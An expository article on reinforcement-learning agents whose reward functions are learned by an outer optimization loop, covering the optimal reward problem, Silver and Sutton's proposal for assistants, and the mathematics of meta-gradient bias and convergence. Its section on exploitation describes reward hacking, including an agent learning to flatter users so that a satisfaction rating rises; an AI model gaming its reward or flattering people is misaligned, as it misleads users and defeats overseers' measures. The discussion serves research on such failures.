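# Learned reward functions adapted by an outer optimization loop, and how stable they are

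## Learning the reward while an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In most applications, a person writes the rule that produces this number, and the rule then stays fixed. A smaller line of research, which took its present form in 2009, adds a second, slower learning process. While agents learn from the reward, an optimizer adjusts the rule so that agents trained on it do better by some separate measure. Some of this work also adjusts the formula by which the agent learns.

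One reason to learn a reward is that good rewards are hard to write by hand. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that even a minor mismatch between a hand-made reward and the intended goal can have unintended and sometimes catastrophic consequences. Another reason is that a reward can specify the goal correctly and still be hard to learn from, for instance because the agent almost never earns it. However, people may be unable to interpret a learned reward, it may change while the agent is still learning from it, and the agent may find ways to earn it that benefit no one.

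### One agent and two loops

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with some barriers. One corner holds food and another holds water, and both stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for one time step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each later step, so after about ten steps on average. The experimenters award one point of what they call fitness for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and nothing for drinking.

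At each step the agent observes a state (here its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty) and picks an action using a rule called its policy. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less. Singh and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

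The agent starts out knowing nothing about the grid. It keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state, and after each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that followed, $s'$ the next state and $b$ any action available there. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the entry changes. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. This method is called Q-learning. The formula doesn't include fitness, so the experimenters can tell the agent what matters only through the four reward numbers.

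Singh and colleagues found that the obvious reward, which copies the fitness count by being positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The rewards that did best also penalized thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness. Other candidates rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agents avoided thirst but collected little fitness.

The agent that trains on the reward is the *inner learner*. The *outer loop* is the slower process that changes the reward according to how well the inner learner does, and the quantity it maximizes, here fitness, is the *outer objective*. In the grid world, the outer loop tried each candidate reward, let agents live out full lives on it, and kept the one with the highest average fitness. Later work mostly uses gradients instead of this kind of search. Two other standard terms are *extrinsic reward*, which defines the task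 the designer wants done, and *intrinsic reward*, which the agent receives because it helps learning. In the example, fitness serves as the extrinsic reward, and the four numbers are the intrinsic reward.

Mathematicians know this structure as bi-level optimization, a problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second problem. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact statement of it for a neighbouring task, the inference of a reward from an expert's demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

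$$\min_r\; L(\pi_r,\mathcal{D})\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi_r\in\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the inner problem of finding a policy $\pi_r$ that earns the most return $J_r$ under reward $r$. The left-hand side is the outer problem of choosing $r$ so that this policy differs as little as possible from the expert's, as measured by $L$. The symbol $\in$ is used because several policies may be equally good under the same reward. These policies may still differ in $L$, so the statement is incomplete unless it specifies which one the inner learner ends up with. Both this paper and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) add a rule for selecting one.

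### The optimal reward problem

For learned intrinsic rewards the usual formal statement is the optimal reward problem, which Singh and his co-workers introduced and which Zheng and colleagues write as

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\;\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\eta(\tau\mid\theta_0)}\big[\,G^{\text{life}}\,\big]\Big],\qquad G^{\text{life}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_{t+1}$$

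$G^{\text{life}}$ is the lifetime return. A lifetime runs from the agent's initialization to the end of its training and usually includes many episodes (attempts at the task). $T$ is the number of steps in the lifetime, $r_{t+1}$ is the *extrinsic* reward that follows step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The history $\tau$ contains all the lifetime's states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings. Chance affects every step, so the same agent could have many different histories. $p_\eta(\tau\mid\theta_0)$ is the probability of each history for an agent that starts with policy parameters $\theta_0$ and learns from the reward with parameters $\eta$. The inner expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over these histories.

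The outer expectation averages over initial policies and tasks. Each new agent draws its initial policy parameters $\theta_0$ from $\Theta$, a distribution of randomly initialized policies, and its task $\mathcal{T}$ from the distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$. The task may change during the agent's lifetime. The intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ is a neural network with adjustable weights $\eta$. So $J(\eta)$ is the average extrinsic return that a new agent collects over its lifetime if it trains on $r_\eta$, and the goal is to find the $\eta$ that maximizes $J$.

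The intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ does not appear in $G^{\text{life}}$. Its parameters affect $G^{\text{life}}$ only through the agent's learning, which Zheng and colleagues write as $\theta_t=f(\theta_{t-1},\eta)$, where the policy parameters after an update depend on those before it and on the reward parameters. Larger intrinsic rewards therefore do not in themselves raise $G^{\text{life}}$, which is high only if agents trained to maximize the intrinsic reward also collect extrinsic reward.

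In practice the two loops interleave. The algorithm draws a task and a random policy, and the agent acts and updates its policy $N$ times using only intrinsic rewards. The outer loop then adjusts the reward parameters $\eta$ slightly using a meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective taken back through those $N$ updates. This cycle repeats until the lifetime ends, when the algorithm keeps the learned reward but draws a new task and a new random policy. The agent tries to maximize intrinsic return within a single episode, while the outer loop tries to maximize extrinsic return across all episodes in the lifetime. The learned reward can therefore encourage the agent to explore an unfamiliar object even if this lowers extrinsic return in one episode, because what the agent learns can raise it in later ones.

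The optimal reward problem differs from the textbook bi-level form in one respect. Its outer problem scores a reward by the agent's performance throughout learning, including early mistakes, rather than by the best policy for that reward. A reward that leads quickly to a decent policy can therefore score higher than one that leads very slowly to an excellent policy.

The optimal reward also depends on the learner. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) defines the optimal intrinsic reward for a specific combination of agent and environment. The reasoning comes from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, in which Sorg, Singh and Lewis separate the designer's reward from the agent's and argue that a different reward helps because real agents have limits. An agent may look only a few steps ahead, or plan with a wrong model of its surroundings, and a well-chosen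 reward can make up for some of the loss. They report that the optimal reward for such agents often leads to behaviour unlike what the designer's own reward would eventually produce. By contrast, potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999, speeds up learning with extra rewards of a special form that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Learned rewards in general have no such proof. A learned reward partly states the goal and partly corrects for one learner's weaknesses, and $J(\eta)$ does not distinguish between these two roles.

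### Reward, return settings and update rule

An outer loop can adapt other things than the reward, and much of the best-known work does. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, left the rewards alone and adapted the settings of the return. One of these is the discount factor. The other controls bootstrapping, the practice of adding up only some of the rewards that actually arrive and filling in the rest with the agent's own estimate. Their formula for the return is

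$$g(\tau_t)=R_{t+1}+\gamma(1-\lambda)\,v(S_{t+1})+\gamma\lambda\, g(\tau_{t+1})$$

where $\tau_t$ is the experience from step $t$ onward, $R_{t+1}$ the next reward, $v(S_{t+1})$ the agent's estimate of what the next state is worth, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the agent trusts its estimate after one step; at $\lambda=1$ it relies on the rewards themselves. The outer loop tunes $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ while the agent trains. To judge the result it computes returns with a fixed reference pair of settings, since otherwise it would be grading the agent with the same ruler it was adjusting.

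A more radical choice is to learn the whole update rule, the formula or network that turns experience into changes to the agent's parameters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) does this with a network called the Learned Policy Gradient. At each step, the network receives the reward, a marker for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and the agent's prediction vectors for the current and next states. From these it computes how to change the action's probability and what the prediction should have been. The predictions have no preset meaning, so the network must learn how to use them.

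The three are nested, since the reward is part of the return and the return is part of most update rules. Zheng and colleagues count their reward function among the parameters of the agent's update. Still, only $r_\eta$ is a learned reward in the strict sense, a function the agent learns from in place of the designer's reward or in addition to it. Evidence about return settings and update rules applies to it to varying degrees.

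Evidence from other two-loop methods applies best to learned rewards when the difficulty comes from the two loops themselves. Xu and colleagues warn that if an agent's discount factor moves from 0 to 1 during training, its value estimates suddenly become poor because they were made for a short-sighted return, and its policy may also have specialized to the old return. A shifting reward causes the same trouble, since value estimates predict sums of rewards. Oh and colleagues found their outer optimization "very hard and unstable" until they added penalty terms, and designers of learned rewards have reason to expect similar difficulty.

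Results on learned return settings, such as the discount factor, reveal little about how agents might exploit a learned reward. A discount factor can make an agent short-sighted, but it cannot reward the agent for something the task never rewards, as a reward network easily can. Return settings are also one or two numbers with standard meanings, so being able to interpret them is little evidence that a reward network can be interpreted. Learned update rules are harder to compare with learned rewards. A rule could weight some rewards heavily and ignore others, which would work like a new reward, but it has no separate reward function to extract and inspect. An update rule's success in new environments is also limited evidence that a learned reward would succeed there. The rule built by Oh and colleagues has an advantage over a reward that depends on states, because it never receives the agent's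 observations or the identity of its actions and can therefore run unchanged in an environment with a different screen and controls.

Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the optimal reward in 2009 and found it by search. They name a 1991 evolutionary study by Ackley and Littman as early work close to their aims. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues replaced search with gradient steps within one agent's life, but their agent was a fixed planning procedure, so only the reward was learned. In 2018, Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients through the updates of a learning agent to adapt return settings, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* used them to learn rewards. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues trained rewards over many lifetimes, and Oh and colleagues learned a complete update rule on toy problems. Google DeepMind followed in 2025 with DiscoRL, an update rule discovered by machine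 on a far larger scale.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Nearly all of this research took place in games and simulations, where a score supplies the outer objective. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed the same structure for agents that work for people. Their essay is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver, who co-wrote several of the papers above, has since left Google DeepMind to found a laboratory called Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

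In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton object to the usual way of training language models, in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted, such as exam results, heart rate or measured carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded signals, for example by saying how a cake tasted after eating it rather than by judging the recipe.

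Silver and Sutton's essay sketches a learned reward because a single grounded signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken; if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. Feedback from the user during the process, such as how satisfied they are, tunes the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals at the low level. They hope it will let a small amount of human data direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

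According to a footnote, one can connect this idea to the older research by treating the human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, and the network as an intrinsic reward built and optimized to maximize that objective. In the notation above, user feedback replaces the extrinsic reward in $G^{\text{life}}$, and the network is $r_\eta$.

Silver and Sutton's safety argument is that developers can often correct a misaligned reward gradually, by trial and error, because the reward can change. In their example of a machine that maximizes paperclip production, signs of human concern would alter the reward before paperclips had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They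 also concede that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret.

The essay presents this as one possible approach and reports no experiment on it. It does not specify how often users must give feedback or how fast the network should respond. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) offers some support. Its outer loop learns how much weight to give an auxiliary reward that a designer has supplied as a hint, and can set that weight to zero if the hint is misleading. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind, but it requires a primary reward that is known to be right, and in their proposal the user's feedback has to fill that role.

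In their work on the optimal reward problem, Zheng and colleagues could discard a policy that had gone wrong and start the next lifetime. An assistant deployed with a real user has no comparable reset, so trial and error works only for mistakes that people notice in time and can undo. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved.

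### Interpretability, stability and resistance to exploitation

Three tests help to compare studies that differ this much in scale and purpose. The first is *interpretability*, or whether a person can predict an agent's behaviour from the reward it trains on. The four numbers of the hungry-thirsty world are easy to read, but predicting that a large reward for not being thirsty will keep the agent from eating requires thinking through how the agent learns. The reward of Zheng and colleagues is much harder to interpret because it is a recurrent network whose output depends on everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading its weights. Interpretation is also difficult because different rewards can do equally well by the outer objective. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* notes that its problem may have several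 optimal solutions, including a trivial one that always ignores the designer's hint, and it adds a penalty term to steer the choice. The reward an outer loop produces may therefore depend as much on such a penalty as on the task.

*Stability* has three senses, and a result in one of them is no evidence for the others.

- *Convergence* means that the outer loop settles down. Sorg and colleagues proved a theorem of this type for their planning agent.
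- *Absence of drift* means that the reward does not wander or oscillate while an agent is learning from it. An outer loop that converges in the end may still have moved the target many times on the way.
- *Transfer* means that the finished reward still works with a new learner or in a new environment. A reward tuned to one agent's limitations might have converged perfectly and be useless to the next agent.

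Drift here means a change in the reward function itself, that is, in $\eta$. The rewards an agent receives may also vary by design. In one task of Zheng and colleagues, the agent searches for a hidden goal, and the reward favours unvisited places until the agent finds the goal, and then only the goal. The reward for a given square changes, but the function that produces it can remain the same.

*Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the adapted reward without serving the reward's intended purpose. The grid-world agents that were hungry but not thirsty are a mild case. Detecting exploitation requires a second measure besides the adapted reward. One can also use that measure to observe *overoptimization*, the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while the true objective falls.

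An agent can exploit either the learned reward or the outer objective. If it exploits $r_\eta$, the outer objective $J(\eta)$ falls, and the outer loop can detect this and correct it by changing the reward. Singh and colleagues' search rejected excessive rewards for water this way. But the outer objective may itself be a flawed measure of what people want. A game score can reward a glitch, and a satisfaction rating can rise because the agent has learned to flatter. In these cases $J(\eta)$ rises as the agent exploits the flaw, so further optimization by the outer loop makes the exploitation worse.

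## Mathematical results on the outer update and its stability

The meta-gradient, or outer gradient, measures how the reward parameters $\eta$ affect the outer objective through the inner learner's updates. The calculation is short for a single update but becomes computationally demanding and inaccurate for long training runs.

### One inner update

Let $J_\eta(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under the reward it trains on, and let $J^{\text{ex}}(\theta)$ be its expected extrinsic return. The inner learner takes one step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $J_\eta$ fastest:

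$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

The outer loop scores the updated policy by $J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')$. Since $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')}{d\eta}=\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')}_{\text{outer factor}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}}_{\text{inner factor}},\qquad \frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

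The inner factor measures how much a change in the reward would have changed the updated policy, and the outer factor measures how much a change in the updated policy would change the extrinsic return. The old parameters $\theta$ are treated as fixed, although they depend partly on earlier versions of the reward.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* estimates both factors from experience, with an algorithm called LIRPG. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and apart from a constant weight on the intrinsic reward, the inner factor is

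$$\alpha\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The outer factor concerns the updated policy, so a literal implementation would need a second episode for every outer step. LIRPG reuses the first episode and divides by the probability that the old policy gave to each action. This technique, importance sampling, corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions.

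### A policy with two actions

Suppose that a task has one state and two actions, A and B. The policy picks A with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is the softmax policy for two actions. The learned reward is $\eta$ for A and 0 for B, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and $\alpha=1$. Then $J_\eta(\theta)=\eta p$ and $J^{\text{ex}}(\theta)=p$. The slope of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, so the inner update is

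$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,p(1-p)$$

and with $p'=\sigma(\theta')$ the outer gradient is

$$\frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}(\theta')}{d\eta}=p'(1-p')\cdot p(1-p)$$

At $\eta=0$ the policy does not move, so $p'=p$ and the gradient is $[p(1-p)]^2$. This is 0.0625 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p=0.99$, more than 600 times smaller. The gradient is positive and a larger $\eta$ favours the better action, so the outer update always moves $\eta$ in the right direction, but more slowly as $p$ approaches 1.

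At $p=0.99$ slow correction does no harm, since the agent already picks the better action. But the formula is symmetric, so the gradient is just as small at $p=0.01$, where an earlier bad reward has trained the agent to pick B. Suppose that $\eta=-1$, the outer step size is also 1, and the policy stays fixed. Bringing $\eta$ back to zero then takes about 16 outer steps at $p=0.5$ and about ten thousand at $p=0.01$. In reality the policy would also move, because the bad reward pushes it further towards B by $p(1-p)$ per step. The correction contains that factor squared, so as the policy becomes more certain, the outer loop slows down more than the inner learner does.

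Learning from samples makes the problem worse. In this example $\eta$ affects only the reward for A, so an episode in which the agent picks B gives no information about $\eta$. At $p=0.01$, the agent picks B in 99 out of 100 episodes on average.

Some of this slowdown comes from the softmax. If the agent adjusted $p$ directly, the outer gradient would be 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. It would still vanish at the edge, because when $p=0$ and $\eta$ is negative, $p$ cannot fall further and a small change in $\eta$ has no effect. A natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, removes $p(1-p)$ from the inner factor but not from the outer one, so the gradient at $p=0.01$ is about 0.01. In general, the outer loop's gradient depends on how much behaviour changes in response to the reward, and the behaviour of an agent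 that has nearly stopped trying alternatives barely changes.

Entropy regularization counteracts this by paying the agent to stay unpredictable. The entropy of the policy, $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, is largest at $p=0.5$. If the agent maximizes $\eta p+\kappa H(p)$, its gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,(\eta-\kappa\theta)$$

which is zero at $\theta^*=\eta/\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\eta=-1$ the agent settles at $p\approx0.12$, and the one-step outer gradient there is about 0.011, a hundred times its value at $p=0.01$. In exchange, the agent picks B 12% of the time even when the reward is right and $\eta=1$. The amount of help also depends on the size of $\kappa$ relative to the reward: with $\kappa=0.1$ the same bad reward drives $p$ below 0.0001. And the entropy gradient itself contains $p(1-p)$, so regularization is better at keeping a policy from becoming deterministic than at reviving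 one that already is.

### Longer training and short horizons

Real agents make thousands or millions of updates. After $N$ of them, the inner factor is a sum over all the steps at which the reward had an influence. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general form, which for a learned reward amounts to

$$\frac{\partial\theta_N}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{N-1}\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J_\eta(\theta_j)\big)\Big]\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_i)$$

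The last term is the direct effect of the reward on step $i$. The product, where $I$ is the identity matrix, carries that effect through every later step. It contains the Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta J_\eta$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the policy changes. Computing the outer gradient this way is called unrolling.

Unrolling a whole training run is rarely practical. The standard method computes the derivatives backwards from the end of the run, so it has to store the agent's parameters at every step. The product of the per-step derivatives can also explode or vanish. For example, 1.01 multiplied by itself a thousand times is about 21,000, while 0.99 gives about 0.00004. The outer loop may also need thousands of updates, each requiring a complete training run. Researchers therefore truncate the calculation and judge a reward by its effect over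 a few inner updates, or a single update in LIRPG.

Truncation changes what the outer loop optimizes. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this effect in outer loops that tune the learning rate of ordinary neural networks. Its simplest test problem is a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others, whose lowest point shifts randomly at every step. A small learning rate lowers the loss quickly by reducing jitter in the steep directions, but the learner then barely moves in the shallow ones. The schedule that minimized the loss at the next step reached an expected loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and reached 4.25.

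Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times that of a schedule chosen for its results at 20,000. In the bowl problem, the bias appears only when there is both noise and unequal steepness, and neural network training usually involves both. Removing the noise only from the lookahead did not help, because the outer loop then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable. A better outer optimizer does not remove the bias either, because it still optimizes the wrong objective, only more effectively.

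These experiments adapted learning rates and momentum, but the result also applies to learned rewards in at least one way. In the two-action example, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ appear in the inner update only as the product $\alpha\eta$, so doubling the learned reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. An outer loop that adapts a reward therefore also adapts the step size, unless the inner optimizer rescales its gradients. A short horizon probably also disfavors rewards for exploration, whose benefits come late, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. In their work on lifetimes, Zheng and colleagues add a learned estimate of the return that will arrive after the unrolled updates.

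### Errors in the estimated gradient

Even over a short horizon, the usual estimate of the outer gradient can be wrong on average, and Liu and colleagues identify two causes.

*Compositional bias* arises because the agent estimates its own gradient from a limited number of episodes. Even if its updated parameters are right on average, the outer gradient is a nonlinear function of them, so its average over the noisy parameters differs from its value at the average parameters. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on this bias that grows exponentially with the number of inner updates and falls with the square root of the number of episodes per update, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. They measure the bias against an ideal learner that follows its exact expected gradient. If the outer loop is meant to serve a learner that takes noisy steps, part of this difference should not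 count as error.

*Hessian bias* is an error in how software computes second derivatives. Changing the policy changes both the probability of each action in the recorded episodes and which episodes the agent would have experienced. The usual training formula gives the correct first derivative, but automatic differentiation of that formula treats the recorded episodes as fixed, so it gets the Hessian wrong. With a single inner update, the product in the formula above is empty, so no Hessian appears and the error cannot occur. Liu and colleagues remark that this makes several well-known methods, including the one Xu and colleagues use for return settings, "coincidentally" unbiased. The error appears when these methods unroll several updates.

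In small random decision problems, Liu and colleagues computed the exact outer gradient for a learned table of rewards and compared estimates against it. With one inner update, estimates from ordinary automatic differentiation correlated with the exact gradient about as well as those from an estimator with a corrected Hessian. With five inner updates, the correlation was low for automatic differentiation but stayed relatively high for the corrected estimator. Liu and colleagues also adapted return settings on eight Atari games, using three lookahead updates. The correction improved scores substantially, and without it an agent with an outer loop could do worse than an agent with no outer loop.

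Unrolling more updates reduces short-horizon bias, but it amplifies sampling error and introduces Hessian terms. One-step methods avoid those terms but use the shortest possible horizon.

### Implicit differentiation and penalty methods

*Implicit differentiation* skips the training history and looks only at its end point. Suppose that the inner learner has reached a solution $\theta^*(\eta)$, where the gradient of its objective is zero. If $\eta$ changes slightly, the solution must move so that the gradient remains zero. Differentiating this condition gives

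$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\eta}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J_\eta(\theta^*)\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}J_\eta(\theta^*)$$

In the two-action example with entropy regularization, the Hessian at the solution is $-\kappa p(1-p)$ and the mixed derivative is $p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, so the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $\eta$ is $1/\kappa$, matching the solution $\theta^*=\eta/\kappa$. The outer gradient is then $p(1-p)/\kappa$, or 0.21 for $\kappa=0.5$ and $\eta=-1$. This is about twenty times the one-step gradient at the same policy because it includes the agent's full response to the reward. Without regularization, the method fails in this example because the best $\theta$ is infinite.

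The inverse Hessian takes the most computation. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, and estimating it from episodes is harder still. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* avoids computing this inverse by using the known fact that, under entropy regularization, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\kappa}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-term value. Differentiating this formula directly requires only the long-term sums of the reward's gradient, which an agent can learn the same way it learns values. The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the best policy.

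*Penalty methods* replace the second derivatives with a comparison of two policies. One policy maximizes the inner objective. The other maximizes the inner objective plus a small weight $w$ times the outer objective. The outer gradient is approximately the difference between the two in how their returns respond to $\eta$, divided by $w$. In the example, the return $\eta p$ rises with $\eta$ at the rate $p$, and the two policies settle at $\eta/\kappa$ and $(\eta+w)/\kappa$, so the estimate is

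$$\frac{\sigma\big((\eta+w)/\kappa\big)-\sigma(\eta/\kappa)}{w}$$

With $w=0.1$ this is about 0.23, while the exact value is 0.21. A smaller $w$ makes the approximation more accurate, but dividing by a small number also magnifies the sampling noise in the difference. In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) evaluate both policies on the same episodes, with suitable weights, so that most of the noise cancels.

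Both approaches assume that the inner learner's solution changes smoothly with the reward. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, drop this assumption. They study agents that must also respect a constraint such as a safety budget, where the best policy may not be unique and may jump when the reward changes slightly. Their outer objective is the expected result of a finite training run. They replace each reward $r$, which lies between $-R$ and $R$, with a random reward of $+2R$ or $-2R$ whose average is $r$. For instance, a reward of $R$ becomes $+2R$ with probability 3/4 and $-2R$ with probability 1/4. The reward parameters then affect training only through these probabilities, which are known exactly. The outer loop can therefore treat the whole training run as one random event and shift the probabilities towards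 random rewards that preceded good results, without differentiating through any update. The resulting gradient is correct on average but needs many samples.

### Convergence theorems

Theorems since 2024 give conditions for a two-loop method to converge and the number of samples it needs. They bound the squared length of the outer gradient. If a method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples to bring that squared length below $\varepsilon$, halving $\varepsilon$ takes $2^3=8$ times as many samples. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* lists earlier rates of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for Thoma and colleagues (2024), $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for Yang and colleagues (2025) and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for Gaur and colleagues (2025). The table gives the 2026 results, leaving out logarithmic factors.

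| Work | Setting | Main assumptions | Samples | Cost of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm*, fixed regularization | Finite states and actions | PL condition, invertible Hessian | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| The same algorithm, regularization fading to zero | Finite states and actions | The same, with a PL constant that shrinks as regularization fades | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
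| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Continuous states and actions, entropy regularization | PL condition, locally isolated solution, bounded log-probabilities | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous states, finite actions, strong regularization towards a reference policy | Specified networks, values that the critic's features represent exactly | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
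| Saxena and Aggarwal | Constrained inner problem | A policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, for every reward | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times |

The PL condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, says that the inner learner can have a small gradient only when it is close to the best achievable return:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\max_{\theta}J_\eta-J_\eta(\theta)\big)\quad\text{for some fixed }\mu>0$$

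This condition makes the inner learner converge at a predictable rate, so the outer loop can rely on its response. The unregularized two-action policy violates it. With $\eta=1$ and $p=0.01$, the agent's return is 0.99 below the maximum of 1, yet its squared gradient is only about 0.0001, and no fixed positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition as $p$ approaches zero. The theorem for finite problems faces the same obstacle. According to *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, the condition holds for a regularized softmax policy if every action's probability stays at or above some positive minimum, but $\mu$ then shrinks with the square of that minimum.

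The difference between fixed and fading regularization explains much of the gap between $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon^{-10}$. Fixed regularization keeps the inner problem well behaved, but the outer loop then optimizes a reward for an agent that is deliberately partly random. The algorithm reaches the original problem by letting the regularization fade, which makes the inner problem harder. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, where the outer loop chose where to place a goal, the version with fixed regularization generally ended with a worse solution to the original problem. When several policies are optimal, fading regularization also selects one, because the regularized policies approach the most random of them.

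Several of these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and one is doubtful even for small problems. The theorem for finite problems requires an invertible Hessian at every policy, with or without regularization. But its softmax policy has one parameter per action, and adding the same constant to all of a state's parameters has no effect, so the Hessian is zero in that direction and cannot be inverted. Removing the redundant parameter does not fully fix this, because in the two-action example the second derivative of $\eta p$ is $\eta p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p=0.5$.

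Deep networks have many more such directions. In a network with ReLU activations, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Each solution therefore lies on a continuous curve of equally good ones, which violates the assumption that it is locally isolated. Gaur and colleagues show that the PL condition can also fail, using a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability but has a stationary point that is not optimal. For one specified type of network, close to its starting point, they derive the curvature they need by regularizing strongly towards a reference policy. Their guarantee covers the best response in that neighbourhood, which may not be the best overall.

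The theorem in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* holds even when the policy network falls short of the ideal policy, but the shortfall leaves an error that more samples don't remove. The methods also need different kinds of access to the environment. Gaur and colleagues restart episodes independently from a fixed starting distribution, while Saxena and Aggarwal need a simulator that can return to any state the agent has visited. This is possible in games but not in a conversation with a real user.

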